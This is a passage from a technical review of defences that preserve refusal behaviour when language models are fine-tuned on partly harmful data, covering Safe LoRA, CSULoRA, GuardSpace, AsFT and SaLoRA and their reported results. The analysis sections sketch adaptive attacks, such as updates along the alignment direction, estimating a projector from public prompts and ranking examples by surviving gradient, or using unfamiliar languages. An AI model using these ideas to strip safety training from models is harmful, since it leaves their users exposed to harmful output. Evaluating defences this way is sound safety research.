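These results are weak evidence of how Safe LoRA would fare against an attacker who sets out to beat it. Lee and colleagues designed both attacks to defeat the removal of the two largest singular directions, without taking the alignment matrix into account. An attacker optimising against V would look for a harmful update that C leaves mostly intact. Such updates plausibly exist, because C treats V and −V alike. An update equal to −V would turn the chat model's matrices back into the base model's, and a strict projection onto V's columns would not change it at all. C would shrink its weaker directions more than its strongest ones. A low-rank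 adapter can only approximate −V, and nobody has shown that the approximation would still remove refusal after the rescaling. Hsu and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may be able to circumvent it.

### What the projection costs the customer

At τ = 1, only 8% to 17% of the update's norm is left. If each update matrix were simply scaled down, all its changes to the layer's output would shrink in the same proportion, including those the customer wanted. Projection shrinks some changes more than others, but C contains no information about the customer's task, so projection can't selectively preserve the changes that help with it.

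Lee and colleagues ran this test on purely harmful data, so it doesn't measure the loss. The summarisation results are encouraging, since Llama-2's word overlap was still 49.71% with about half of the matrices (34) projected. But Hsu and colleagues found that projecting more matrices tends to hurt performance, and summarising short dialogues in a set style may need less of the update than a harder task would.

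How much usefulness a repair seems to preserve also depends on the measure. Lee and colleagues took adapters trained on mixtures of useful and harmful data and removed just enough singular directions to restore refusal. On average, the repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the probability they assigned to reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own written answers matched the references. A provider who checked only the first figure would think the repair had barely reduced the benefit of fine-tuning. Nobody has made the same comparison for Safe LoRA at τ = 1, which removes much more of the update.

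### Softening the projection

In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this drawback. Their method also starts from V, but it considers both the directions a layer reads from and the directions it writes to. For each, it keeps enough of V's main directions to cover 95% of V's energy. This divides the update into four blocks, depending on whether the read and write directions each lie inside or outside the alignment subspace.

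CSULoRA keeps the block that lies inside on both sides and multiplies each of the others by 1/(1 + λ), where

λ = E_block / (E_inside + 0.05 E_total)

and E is the energy. If one outside block holds almost the whole update, λ is close to 20 and the block shrinks to about 5% of its size. If the inside block and one outside block hold half the energy each, the outside block keeps 52%. An outside block with a tenth of the energy, when the inside block has the rest, keeps 90%. The method therefore needs no threshold, and a final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

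Two models were trained on 20,000 examples, 5% of them unsafe, and attack success was measured by matching refusal phrases. The task score is average accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

| Model and method | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, before fine-tuning | 2.69% | 73.57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 60.58% | 82.96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe LoRA | 62.12% | 80.89% |
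| Llama-3.2-3B, CSULoRA | 1.73% | 79.20% |
| Gemma-3-4B, before fine-tuning | 2.50% | 76.50% |
| Gemma-3-4B, LoRA | 48.85% | 84.42% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA | 4.04% | 85.06% |
| Gemma-3-4B, CSULoRA | 1.35% | 85.78% |

CSULoRA restored refusal on both models, but lost about 40% of the task improvement on Llama and none on Gemma. Safe LoRA, at its released default threshold of τ = 0.5, worked on Gemma but not at all on Llama. So a threshold that suits one model can be useless on another, which is a practical argument for a method without a threshold.

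Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested only one attack, the fixed 5% mixture, with one random seed. They did not test an adaptive attacker or compare CSULoRA with plain shrinking. An attacker could try to exploit the formula in two ways. An update along −V lies inside the alignment subspace, except for the small part that the 95% cut-off excludes, so CSULoRA would preserve it almost exactly. Because the penalty depends on relative energy, adding harmless energy to the inside block would also protect whatever lies outside it. Whether either approach works in practice is an open question.

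CSULoRA has done much worse in other tests, even without an adaptive attacker. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, tested it on adapters trained for eight professional domains without any safety examples. CSULoRA lowered average attack success only from 54.14% to 43.63%, and Safe LoRA left it at 53.71%. They were promoting a rival method, but they gave CSULoRA the instruction-tuned model and reference weights it requires.

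Their explanation is that no single subspace suits every adapter. They trained pairs of adapters that differed only in whether the data included safety examples, then compared the changes that made the adapters safe across domains. These changes were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.028. The change that makes a medical adapter safe apparently has little in common with the one that makes a legal adapter safe, but V is the same for both.

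## GuardSpace: keeping responses to sampled harmful prompts fixed

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA find their directions by comparing two sets of weights, so neither can guarantee anything about the reply to a particular harmful prompt. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardSpace, in which the defender runs a few hundred harmful prompts through the safety-trained model and records the activations at each layer. Throughout fine-tuning, each layer's weight update ΔW must satisfy the null-space condition ΔW X = 0, where X is the layer's recorded activations, so that its outputs on them stay the same. If the null space is exact, harmful training can't change how the model processes the sampled prompts, so an attacker has to rely on whatever the sample misses.

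### Building the projector

For each weight matrix W, the defender stacks the recorded activations as the columns of a matrix X, one column per token. The next step is to compute

C = XXᵀ = QΛQᵀ,

where the columns of Q are the eigenvectors of C, which are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal of Λ holds their eigenvalues. The eigenvalue that belongs to an eigenvector q equals ‖Xᵀq‖², the total energy of the sampled activations along q. If it is zero, no sampled activation has any component in that direction. The defender collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero in a matrix Q̂ and forms the projector

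P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ,

which satisfies PX = 0.

The projector then becomes part of the layer, which computes

(W′ + BAP)x, with W′ = W − B₀A₀P.

B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. Subtracting B₀A₀P makes the layer identical to the original when training begins, and training then changes only B and A. BAPX = 0 whatever values B and A reach, so the layer's outputs on the sampled activations remain WX.

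The guarantee carries over from layer to layer, as long as every matrix that training changes has its own projector. If the lowest layer's outputs on a sampled prompt stay the same, the next layer receives the same activations as before, and so on up the network. The model's probabilities for the first token of its reply therefore can't change. Zhang and colleagues describe collecting activations from prompts, not replies, so later tokens have no such guarantee. Protecting the first token is still useful because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens.

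Because P is part of the layer, the guarantee doesn't depend on the optimiser. A provider can merge W′ + BAP into a single matrix after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run. In the expanded version that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, preparation took 17 to 25 minutes for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Where the adapter starts

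GuardSpace initializes the adapter from the part of W that contributes least to the layer's output on harmful prompts, whereas an ordinary LoRA adapter starts with B at zero. The defender decomposes WC into UΣVᵀ, then multiplies by C⁻¹ to recover W as a sum of rank-one pieces, σᵢuᵢ(vᵢᵀC⁻¹). The 128 pieces with the smallest σᵢ become the starting adapter, and the other pieces stay frozen.

These pieces are supposed to be irrelevant to safety, and discarding them barely affected refusal on Llama-2-7B-Chat. But the adapter's starting values don't limit what it can learn. Training can turn a piece that initially does nothing on harmful prompts into one that suppresses refusal, and only P prevents that.

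### Whether any eigenvalue is really zero

An exact null space may not exist. The attention matrices in Llama-2-7B take activations with 4,096 dimensions. Zhang and colleagues build the projector from 520 prompts, which would supply 4,160 activations even at eight tokens each. In most layers a token's activation depends on the words before it, so few of these vectors repeat, and they probably span the whole space. If they do, C has no zero eigenvalue, P is zero and the adapter can't learn anything. The lowest layer may be an exception, because its attention inputs depend only on the token itself and the prompts reuse many of the same words.

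Training with GuardSpace raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from about 13% to 28%. The projection must therefore have kept some directions for weight updates, most likely by treating small eigenvalues as zero. A diagram labels the retained eigenvalues "≈ 0", but neither version of the paper gives a cut-off or the number of directions kept.

Related methods do give their rules for choosing the null space. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which Zhang and colleagues cite, uses a null space to change individual facts in a model without disturbing others. It estimates C from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Since eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, it keeps the directions whose eigenvalues are no higher than 0.01. *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning* (2024) instead sets the cut-off where the curve of sorted singular values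 bends most sharply. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), another null-space defence, uses an extended selection rule to get around the limit on sample size.

With a cut-off, the guarantee weakens to a bound. Suppose the defender keeps every direction with an eigenvalue of at most ε, and call the change that training makes to the layer MP. The squared shifts in the layer's output, summed over all sampled activations, are

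‖MPX‖² = tr(MPCPMᵀ) ≤ ε‖MP‖².

At ε = 0.01, the combined shift can be as much as a tenth of the update's norm, so the sampled outputs are no longer guaranteed to stay fixed as the update grows. Doubling the update doubles the possible shift, and an attacker can enlarge the update by training for longer. The effect of the cut-off also depends on the sample. C is a sum over tokens, not an average, so its eigenvalues rise as the defender adds prompts, and a fixed ε then keeps fewer directions.

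This leakage has caused problems in fact editing. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) report in *BetaEdit* that C is typically full-rank there, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. They made 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit and measured how far the outputs that were meant to stay fixed had moved. The drift grew with the number of edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, an editing method without a null-space constraint. To reduce it, they keep the projector but add back a penalty on changes to the protected outputs. Small leaks can also accumulate over gradient steps in fine-tuning, although fine-tuning differs from a long series of separate edits. A provider could add the same penalty to GuardSpace.

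### What survives a projected step

Even a perfect projector gives no direct guarantee for prompts outside the sample. How well those prompts are protected depends on how much they overlap with the sample and with the training data.

Consider one training step with step size η on activations xᵢ with error signals δᵢ. To keep the algebra simple, let training change the whole matrix M in W′ + MP, without splitting it into B and A. The gradient with respect to M is Σ δᵢ(Pxᵢ)ᵀ, so the step adds −η Σ δᵢ(Pxᵢ)ᵀ to M. For a new prompt whose activation is x′, the layer's output changes by

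−η Σ δᵢ (Pxᵢ)·(Px′).

Without the projector, the inner product would be xᵢ·x′. If the new prompt's activation x′ lies within the span of the sampled activations, then Px′ = 0 and no training data can affect the response through this layer. If all the training activations lie within that span, every Pxᵢ is zero and the layer learns nothing. Damage therefore requires both the training activations and the test prompt's activation to have components outside the span. A low-rank adapter weights the terms differently, but either condition still makes the change zero.

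Suppose a layer has three input dimensions, and the sampled harmful prompts span the first two, so P keeps only the third coordinate. An openly harmful training example has the activation (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), and a benign-looking one has (0.2, 0.1, 0.97). After training, someone enters an unsampled harmful prompt with the activation (0.8, 0.4, 0.45).

The openly harmful example's inner product with this prompt is 0.72 + 0.16 + 0.045 = 0.925. Projection removes all but the last term, leaving 0.045, about 5% of the original. For the benign-looking example, projection reduces the inner product only from 0.637 to 0.437, leaving 69%. The openly harmful example had the larger influence on the prompt before projection, but the benign-looking one has almost ten times as much afterward.

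The inner product gives only the strength of the influence, and whether that influence is harmful depends on δ. If the benign-looking example is a maths problem with its solution, δ favours the tokens of that solution, and the worst effect may be that the model becomes slightly more likely to answer with numbers. If the example trains the model to obey any instruction, δ may well favour compliance, and the projection leaves most of that effect in place. Identity-shifting data are an obvious candidate for such an attack.

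### Training until the harmful data fit

The formula describes a single step, and the projection can protect much less over many steps. In the same example, a step on the openly harmful activation changes the output on that activation in proportion to the activation's squared length. The squared length is 0.98 without projection and 0.01 with it, so the model learns the example about a hundred times more slowly. The loss on the example therefore stays high, and δ keeps changing the weights.

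If training continues until the model fits the harmful example, the update must become large in the only direction the projection allows. Changing the output on that example by 1 requires a third coordinate of 10, because 0.1 × 10 = 1. The same update changes the output on the unseen prompt by 0.45 × 10 = 4.5. Without the projector, gradient training would fit the example equally well while changing the output on the unseen prompt by only 0.94. In this case, the projection protects the unseen prompt only if training stops before the model has fitted the harmful data.

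A real model has many layers and thousands of dimensions, and it might fit the data in ways that affect other prompts less. Zhang and colleagues tracked attack success on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, over ten passes through the training data. Attack success stayed near zero with the projector, but rose above 20% after about seven passes without it. A random projector didn't help. The long-run problem did not appear within ten passes, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train for longer or report how well the protected model had fitted the harmful examples.

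### Results on mixed data

The main experiments used 1,000 training examples, normally 900 from a useful task and 100 drawn at random from a public set of harmful examples. The harmful score is the share of replies that the moderation model Beaver-Dam-7B flags as unsafe when the tested model answers harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. For Llama-2-7B-Chat with GSM8K as the useful task, the score was 4.4% for the original model, 3.6% with the full method, and 52.0% without the projector.

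Zhang and colleagues repeated this comparison on Mistral-7B-Instruct and on AG News, where the task is to sort news stories by topic. The table shows harmful scores as percentages.

| Version | Llama-2, GSM8K | Llama-2, AG News | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0 | 17.6 | 60.0 | 54.8 |
| Special starting values only | 52.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
| Projector only | 5.2 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
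| Full GuardSpace | 3.6 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

Nearly all of the protection comes from the projector. Without it, the special starting values made Llama-2 much less safe on AG News than ordinary LoRA did, possibly because GuardSpace's adapter has rank 128, compared with 8 for the ordinary one, and therefore far more capacity to learn from the harmful examples.

GuardSpace also kept the harmful scores of other models close to their original values after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The score was 3.2% for Qwen-2-7B, 2.8% for Gemma-2-9B and 12.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The original Llama-3.1-8B scored 9.6%, and ordinary LoRA raised this to 74.0%. The Llama result compares well with freezing the lower layers of the same model, where Lee and colleagues found that refusal collapsed with only 15 harmful examples in a set of 100. GuardSpace withstood 100 harmful examples in a set of 1,000, although the two experiments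 measured safety differently and used different shares of harmful examples.

Some of the scores are better than the projector alone should produce, since it can at best keep the model's behaviour as it was. After training on SST-2, the task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, Llama-2 scored 1.2%, below the original model's 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues credit the projector, but a model trained to reply with one-word labels may write less that a classifier could flag. The baseline is also uncertain, because the team reported the original model's score as 2.4% in 2025 and 4.4% in 2026.

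### Comparison with Safe LoRA and AsFT

The method that Zhang and colleagues call the state of the art comes from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*. Like Safe LoRA, it takes the difference d between the aligned and unaligned weights as the safe direction. But it acts during training and adds a penalty to the loss,

λ‖(I − d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ)ΔW‖²,

which grows with the part of the update that lies outside d's column space. In support of this choice, Yang and colleagues moved the weights of three models along different directions. Llama-2 tolerated a change about 13 times as large along d as along a direction they had obtained from harmful fine-tuning before it became unsafe.

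According to the formula, the penalty is zero when d is square and invertible, yet it clearly had an effect in practice. The strict projection that Hsu and colleagues started from raises the same puzzle.

The table compares the methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat with GSM8K, at different harmful shares of the training data.

| | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | – | Aligned and unaligned weights | Aligned and unaligned weights | A few hundred harmful prompts |
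| When it acts | – | After training | During training, as a penalty | During training, as a fixed constraint |
| What it restricts | – | Directions a layer writes to | Directions a layer writes to | Directions a layer reads from |
| Harmful score, no harmful data | 8.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| Harmful score, 5% harmful | 40.8% | 22.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Harmful score, 10% harmful | 56.0% | 36.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
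| Harmful score, 15% harmful | 34.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% | 2.8% |
| Harmful score, 20% harmful | 60.0% | 40.8% | 20.8% | 2.4% |
| Task accuracy, 10% harmful | 23.8% | 23.6% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Task accuracy, 20% harmful | 24.6% | 24.0% | 24.8% | 24.4% |

AsFT weakens steadily as the share of harmful data rises, and GuardSpace does not. This may be because AsFT penalizes leaving the safe subspace, while GuardSpace imposes a constraint. With more harmful data, leaving the subspace can lower the training loss by more than the penalty adds. GuardSpace's adapter cannot respond to a direction that P deletes, however much harmful data there is.

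Zhang and colleagues probably copied their results for ordinary LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT at a 10% harmful share without running the methods again, since the scores and accuracies are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published. Those methods used rank-8 adapters, so GuardSpace's rank-128 adapter may account for part of its advantage in accuracy. The larger adapter probably doesn't explain GuardSpace's lower harmful scores, since extra capacity should help harmful training as well. The results also vary a good deal from run to run. Ordinary LoRA scored 56.0% with 10% harmful data, 34.0% with 15% and 60.0% with 20%, and Zhang and colleagues report no spread across random seeds. A difference of one or two points therefore means little, but the gap between 2.4% and 20.8% is probably real.

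GSM8K is also harder than AG News for the older methods. On AG News with 20% harmful data, Yang and colleagues measured 20.0% for Safe LoRA, less than half its score on GSM8K, and 6.0% for AsFT, less than a third of its score on GSM8K. Safe LoRA projected a fixed 40 layers in the GuardSpace comparison, whereas Hsu and colleagues had chosen more matrices as the harmful share rose. On Mistral with GSM8K, Safe LoRA did slightly better than GuardSpace, scoring 12.0% compared with 12.4%. On Llama-2, SABT, which restrains training most strongly on the first few tokens of a reply, was the safest of the older methods on average. It scored 4.0% on GSM8K, close to GuardSpace's 3.6%, but its accuracy was only 21.8%, compared with 28.0% for GuardSpace.

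### How well a few hundred prompts cover the rest

The surviving-influence formula implies that an unseen harmful prompt x′ is safe to the extent that Px′ is small. The harmful score on GSM8K depended heavily on how many prompts were used to build the projector. With 120 prompts it was 24.8%, worse than AsFT's 14.4%. It fell to 4.4% with 220 prompts and stayed between 3.6% and 5.2% with 320 to 520. Accuracy hardly changed, at 28.2% with 120 prompts and 28.0% with 520, so the larger sample evidently still left enough directions for the maths task.

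A provider therefore seems to need only a few hundred prompts, at least for test prompts of this kind. The source of the prompts mattered less than their number. Zhang and colleagues built projectors from AdvBench, OR-Bench, RealToxicityPrompts and a mixture of the three, and each gave a lower harmful score than AsFT. They call the default sample RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, but cite and link to SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model ought to refuse, so it is somewhat unclear what the sample contained. Requests would probably cover the test prompts much better than sentence openings.

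Zhang and colleagues tested coverage more directly by building a projector from 520 prompts in ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements about minority groups. These prompts covered only gender and sexuality, race and nationality, and religion. They then tested the fine-tuned model on 340 prompts about disability. With GuardSpace, two replies (0.59%) were unsafe, the same as with the original model. The rate was 3.82% with AsFT and 34.41% with ordinary LoRA.

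Their conclusion that the projector generalises to unseen families of attack is too strong. Hate speech about religion and hate speech about disability differ in target but share a genre, a source and much of their wording. To show that the two sets differ, they report an average cosine similarity of 0.26 between embeddings of the prompts from a separate text model. They give no comparable figure for prompts within one set, so it is hard to tell whether 0.26 is low. Sentence similarity in another model also doesn't determine Px′ at each layer of this one.

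A better measure would be ‖Px′‖²/‖x′‖², the share of a prompt's energy that lies outside the sampled span. It is about 20% for the unseen prompt in the three-dimensional example. A defender could compute it for any prompt at every layer without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues don't report it, but they measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's internal vectors on 180 harmful BeaverTails prompts. The average distance from the original model was 1.74 with GuardSpace and 9.71 with ordinary LoRA. So the projector kept the vectors for these prompts fairly steady but not fixed, as one would expect if Px′ was small but not zero.

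GuardSpace's protection also varied between test sets. On OR-Bench, its harmful score was 4.12%, slightly below the original model's 5.04%. On HEx-PHI, its harmful score was 18.79%, compared with 15.15% for the original model and 12.73% for AsFT. But the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a separate measure, was only 3.33% for GuardSpace and 13.64% for AsFT, so the two measures rank these methods in opposite order.

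Work on fact editing again suggests that a sample covering one model's behaviour well may leave important parts of another's unprotected. *Moir* (2026) compared two versions of AlphaEdit that computed C from different text, with the cut-off tuned separately for each model. The choice of text made little difference on OLMo2 and Llama 3. On Qwen3, editing reduced maths and coding scores to nearly zero when C was computed from Wikipedia text, but left them close to their original level when C was computed from the alternative text.

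The projector could also preserve too much. If it keeps the model's responses fixed on anything that resembles a harmful prompt, customers may find it hard to correct excessive refusals or train the model for legitimate work on sensitive subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested only three borderline questions, which the model handled sensibly. More reassuringly, after training on SST-2, the model scored 45.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The original model scored 46.1%, and the model trained with ordinary LoRA scored 42.5%.

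### What random mixing leaves untested

Neither version of the paper tests an adaptive attacker, who would choose training examples with the projector in mind. The later version's appendix varies the model, the test prompts and the prompts used to build the projector, but the harmful training data are always a random sample.

A random draw of openly harmful examples is probably the easiest case for GuardSpace. The examples resemble the harmful prompts in the sample, so their activations should lie mostly within its span, and P removes most of what the model would learn from them. Raising the harmful share from 5% to 20% adds more examples of the same kind. The flat scores in the table are therefore expected from the formula, but they don't show what would happen with examples whose gradients stay large after projection. The maths problems in the mixture probably lie further outside the span,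 but their error signals push the model towards correct arithmetic, not compliance.

An attacker who knows the defence could look for examples that combine the two. If the model is public, they can run it on AdvBench or a similar public dataset, compute an approximate P, and rank candidate examples by how much of their gradient remains after projection. They don't need the defender's exact prompts, because projectors built from several datasets worked about equally well, which suggests they delete many of the same directions. If the provider keeps the weights secret, the attacker would have to estimate P from another model, and nobody has tested how well this works.

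The attacker may also control Px′, the other half of the inner product. Someone who fine-tunes a model for their own use also writes the prompts afterwards, and can phrase a harmful request in a language, code or format that the sample doesn't contain. This makes Px′ larger, and training examples in the same unusual form make Pxᵢ larger. The original model may still refuse such a request, but the projector would do little to keep it refusing after training. A defender could add more languages and formats to the sample, but each one takes away directions that customers need for their own tasks.

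## SaLoRA: benign data compared with poisoned data

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) restricts the directions an adapter writes to, whereas GuardSpace restricts the directions it reads from. SaLoRA also needs only a few hundred harmful prompts. Other researchers have since tested it on poisoned data, which mixes openly harmful examples with useful ones, and found that it protected refusal much less than it had on benign data.

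### Restricting what the adapter can write

The defender runs about 300 harmful prompts, each with a safe response, through the original model. If X holds a layer's activations on these tokens, WX holds the layer's outputs, which Li, Si and colleagues treat as the model's safety features. The defender takes the 32 directions that hold the most energy in WX (its top left singular vectors), collects them in a matrix U, and forms the safety module

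S = I − UUᵀ.

The layer then computes

(W′ + SBA)x, with W′ = W − SB₀A₀,

where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. S stays fixed while training changes B and A.

The aim is to keep whatever the adapter adds on harmful prompts perpendicular to the original outputs. Nobody knows B and A before training, so Li, Si and colleagues work with an upper bound on the overlap,

‖(BA − B₀A₀)X‖ · ‖SWX‖,

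and choose U to make the second factor as small as possible. Setting S to zero would make it vanish, but would also disable the adapter, so they fix the number of deleted directions in advance. Nothing limits the first factor, which grows as training changes the adapter.

S also makes the task harder to learn. With ordinary starting values, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA on commonsense questions. Li, Si and colleagues therefore start the adapter from the largest singular pieces of W, projected onto the output directions that the layer uses most on the customer's data. GuardSpace does nearly the reverse, starting from the pieces that contribute least on harmful prompts. Preparing SaLoRA's safety module and starting values took about seven minutes, compared with three hours of training.

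S keeps a layer's output unchanged along the 32 protected directions for any given input. In a Llama-2-7B layer with 4,096 outputs, the output can still change in the other 4,064 directions. Suppose a layer with two outputs produces (0, 5) on a harmful prompt, and S protects the second output. Without S, harmful training might add (2, −5) and erase the 5. S reduces that change to (2, 0), so the output becomes (2, 5). But if the next layer computes its refusal signal as the second number minus 2.5 times the first, the signal still falls from 5 to 0.

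Unlike GuardSpace's guarantee, SaLoRA's doesn't carry over from layer to layer, because a permitted change in one layer alters the input to the next.

### Results on benign data

Li, Si and colleagues fine-tuned four models for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They built the safety module from 70% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and tested on the other 30%, using Llama Guard 3 to classify replies as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe replies with rank-16 adapters.

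| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA prevented most of the damage on all four models. On Mistral, the rate of harmful responses ended well below its original level, though a method that only preserves existing behaviour shouldn't lower it. Li, Si and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened Mistral's other features and left the protected ones relatively stronger.

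The safety module and the test prompts came from the same dataset, so the table is weak evidence of how SaLoRA handles unfamiliar requests. Better evidence comes from a smaller comparison of Llama-2-7B-Chat on JailbreakBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, where LoRA scored 37% and SaLoRA 3%. SaLoRA also didn't reduce accuracy relative to LoRA. After training on commonsense questions with rank-16 adapters, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 62.9% correctly with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA.

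In *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar but smaller benefit while testing a rival method. They also trained on Alpaca, and measured the share of replies that a moderation model flagged. Averaged over Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 32.5% before fine-tuning, 37.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 30.6% with SaLoRA. These results are independent evidence that SaLoRA prevents accidental damage, at least on this dataset.

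### The independent test with harmful data

In their May 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues tested SaLoRA on benign and poisoned data under a common protocol, using two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The benign set was 5,000 Alpaca examples. For the poisoned set, they mixed in 250 openly harmful question-and-answer pairs from AdvBench, about 5% of the data. They then gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted every reply without a refusal keyword as a successful attack.

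| Model | Data | Method | Refusal rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (original model) | – | 82% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Benign | LoRA | 95% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Benign | SaLoRA | 99% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% harmful | LoRA | 4% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% harmful | SaLoRA | 16% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | None (original model) | – | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Benign | LoRA | 99% | 1% |
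| Qwen3-4B | Benign | SaLoRA | 99% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% harmful | LoRA | 6% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% harmful | SaLoRA | 12% | 88% |

Li, Liu and colleagues conclude that SaLoRA is suited to preventing unintended damage but offers only partial protection against poisoned data. Their results support the claim about poisoned data well. With harmful data, SaLoRA saved 12 refusals in 100 on Llama and six on Qwen, and the Qwen difference is small enough to be chance.

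Their benign test is weak evidence that SaLoRA protects against accidental damage, because there was almost no damage to prevent. Ordinary LoRA raised Llama's refusal rate by 13 points and lowered Qwen's by one. Some of Llama's rise may only reflect a change in how it words refusals. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the same original model with a broader list of refusal phrases and found that the model failed to refuse only 2.7% of AdvBench prompts, compared with the 18% measured here. The main evidence that SaLoRA prevents accidental damage therefore comes from the experiments in which ordinary fine-tuning did cause harm.

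The experiments show that benign and poisoned data pose different problems. Fine-tuning on benign data weakens refusal as a side effect, since the loss rewards good answers to ordinary questions and complying with harmful requests does nothing to lower it. If a defence deletes the directions in which the side effect mostly occurs, the loss creates no particular pressure to weaken refusal in some other way. When the data is harmful, the loss stays high until the model complies, so every training step pushes towards compliance through whatever directions remain, much as the attacks on frozen models worked through the layers that were still writable. A good result on benign data is therefore very little evidence of how a defence will perform against an attacker.

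### Possible reasons for the weak result

Three more tests on poisoned data help narrow down why SaLoRA did so badly. Wu and colleagues mixed harmful examples into Alpaca at three different rates. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues included SaLoRA in their comparison on 20,000 examples. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) trained on 1,000 examples for 20 passes, with three random seeds.

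The table shows the share of unsafe or unrefused replies. The tests measure harm differently, so the last column gives the share of LoRA's damage that SaLoRA prevented.

| Test and model | Harmful share | Before | LoRA | SaLoRA | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 18% | 96% | 84% | 15% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 5% | 0% | 94% | 88% | 6% |
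| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 5% | 2.7% | 60.6% | 40.6% | 35% |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | 5% | 2.5% | 48.9% | 54.6% | None |
| Wu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 5% | 30.9% | 37.4% | 31.3% | 94% |
| Wu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 15% | 30.9% | 43.8% | 35.0% | 68% |
| Wu and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 25% | 30.9% | 47.4% | 38.1% | 56% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B | 5% | 35.0% | 42.5% | 43.0% | None |
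| Entesari and Fazlyab, Qwen-3.5-4B | 50% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 54.0% | 3% |

SaLoRA may have failed in some tests because the harmful prompts used to build its safety module were too unlike the test prompts. Prompt coverage mattered for GuardSpace, which did badly with only 120 prompts, and it may have hurt SaLoRA in Marchenko Breneur and colleagues' test, where the module was built from 64 safety samples. It probably does not explain the other failures. Li, Liu and colleagues say they kept each method's original core settings. If those settings include the source of the safety prompts, the module and the harmful training pairs both came from AdvBench. Entesari and Fazlyab drew their safety data, harmful data and test prompts from BeaverTails, with 5,000 pairs in the safety set, and SaLoRA still had no visible effect.

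A protected subspace of 32 directions may be too small. On benign data, Li, Si and colleagues found that protecting 16 directions gave 4% unsafe replies on AdvBench, 32 gave 3–4% and 64 gave 1%, so the number made little difference. But benign training puts little pressure on the unprotected directions, and nobody has repeated the comparison with harmful data.

Entesari and Fazlyab's results suggest that their version of SaLoRA removed very little. On GSM8K, with half of the data harmful, Qwen-3.5-4B reached 65.5% accuracy with SaLoRA and 63.3% with ordinary training, and the harmful scores were also nearly equal (65.6% and 63.7%). Safe LoRA and AsFT kept the harmful score at about 35%, but accuracy stayed below 14%, so they also kept the model from learning the maths. Entesari and Fazlyab describe SaLoRA as projecting "a safety direction" out of the gradient. If they meant a single direction,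 their test put SaLoRA at a disadvantage compared with a test of the original design.

**Training strength.** Stronger harmful training should overcome a partial restriction more easily. *SC-LoRA* (2025), which proposes another subspace method, reports that raising the learning rate on poisoned data sharply reduced the safety of ordinary LoRA. Wu and colleagues' test is the best evidence that the amount of harmful data matters for SaLoRA, because only the share of harmful data changed. When that share rose from 5% to 25%, the damage SaLoRA prevented fell from 94% to 56%. The 94% figure is rough because it rests on a gap of about six points, but the trend is clear. The same pattern would help explain Li, Liu and colleagues' result, since their attack did far more damage to begin with.

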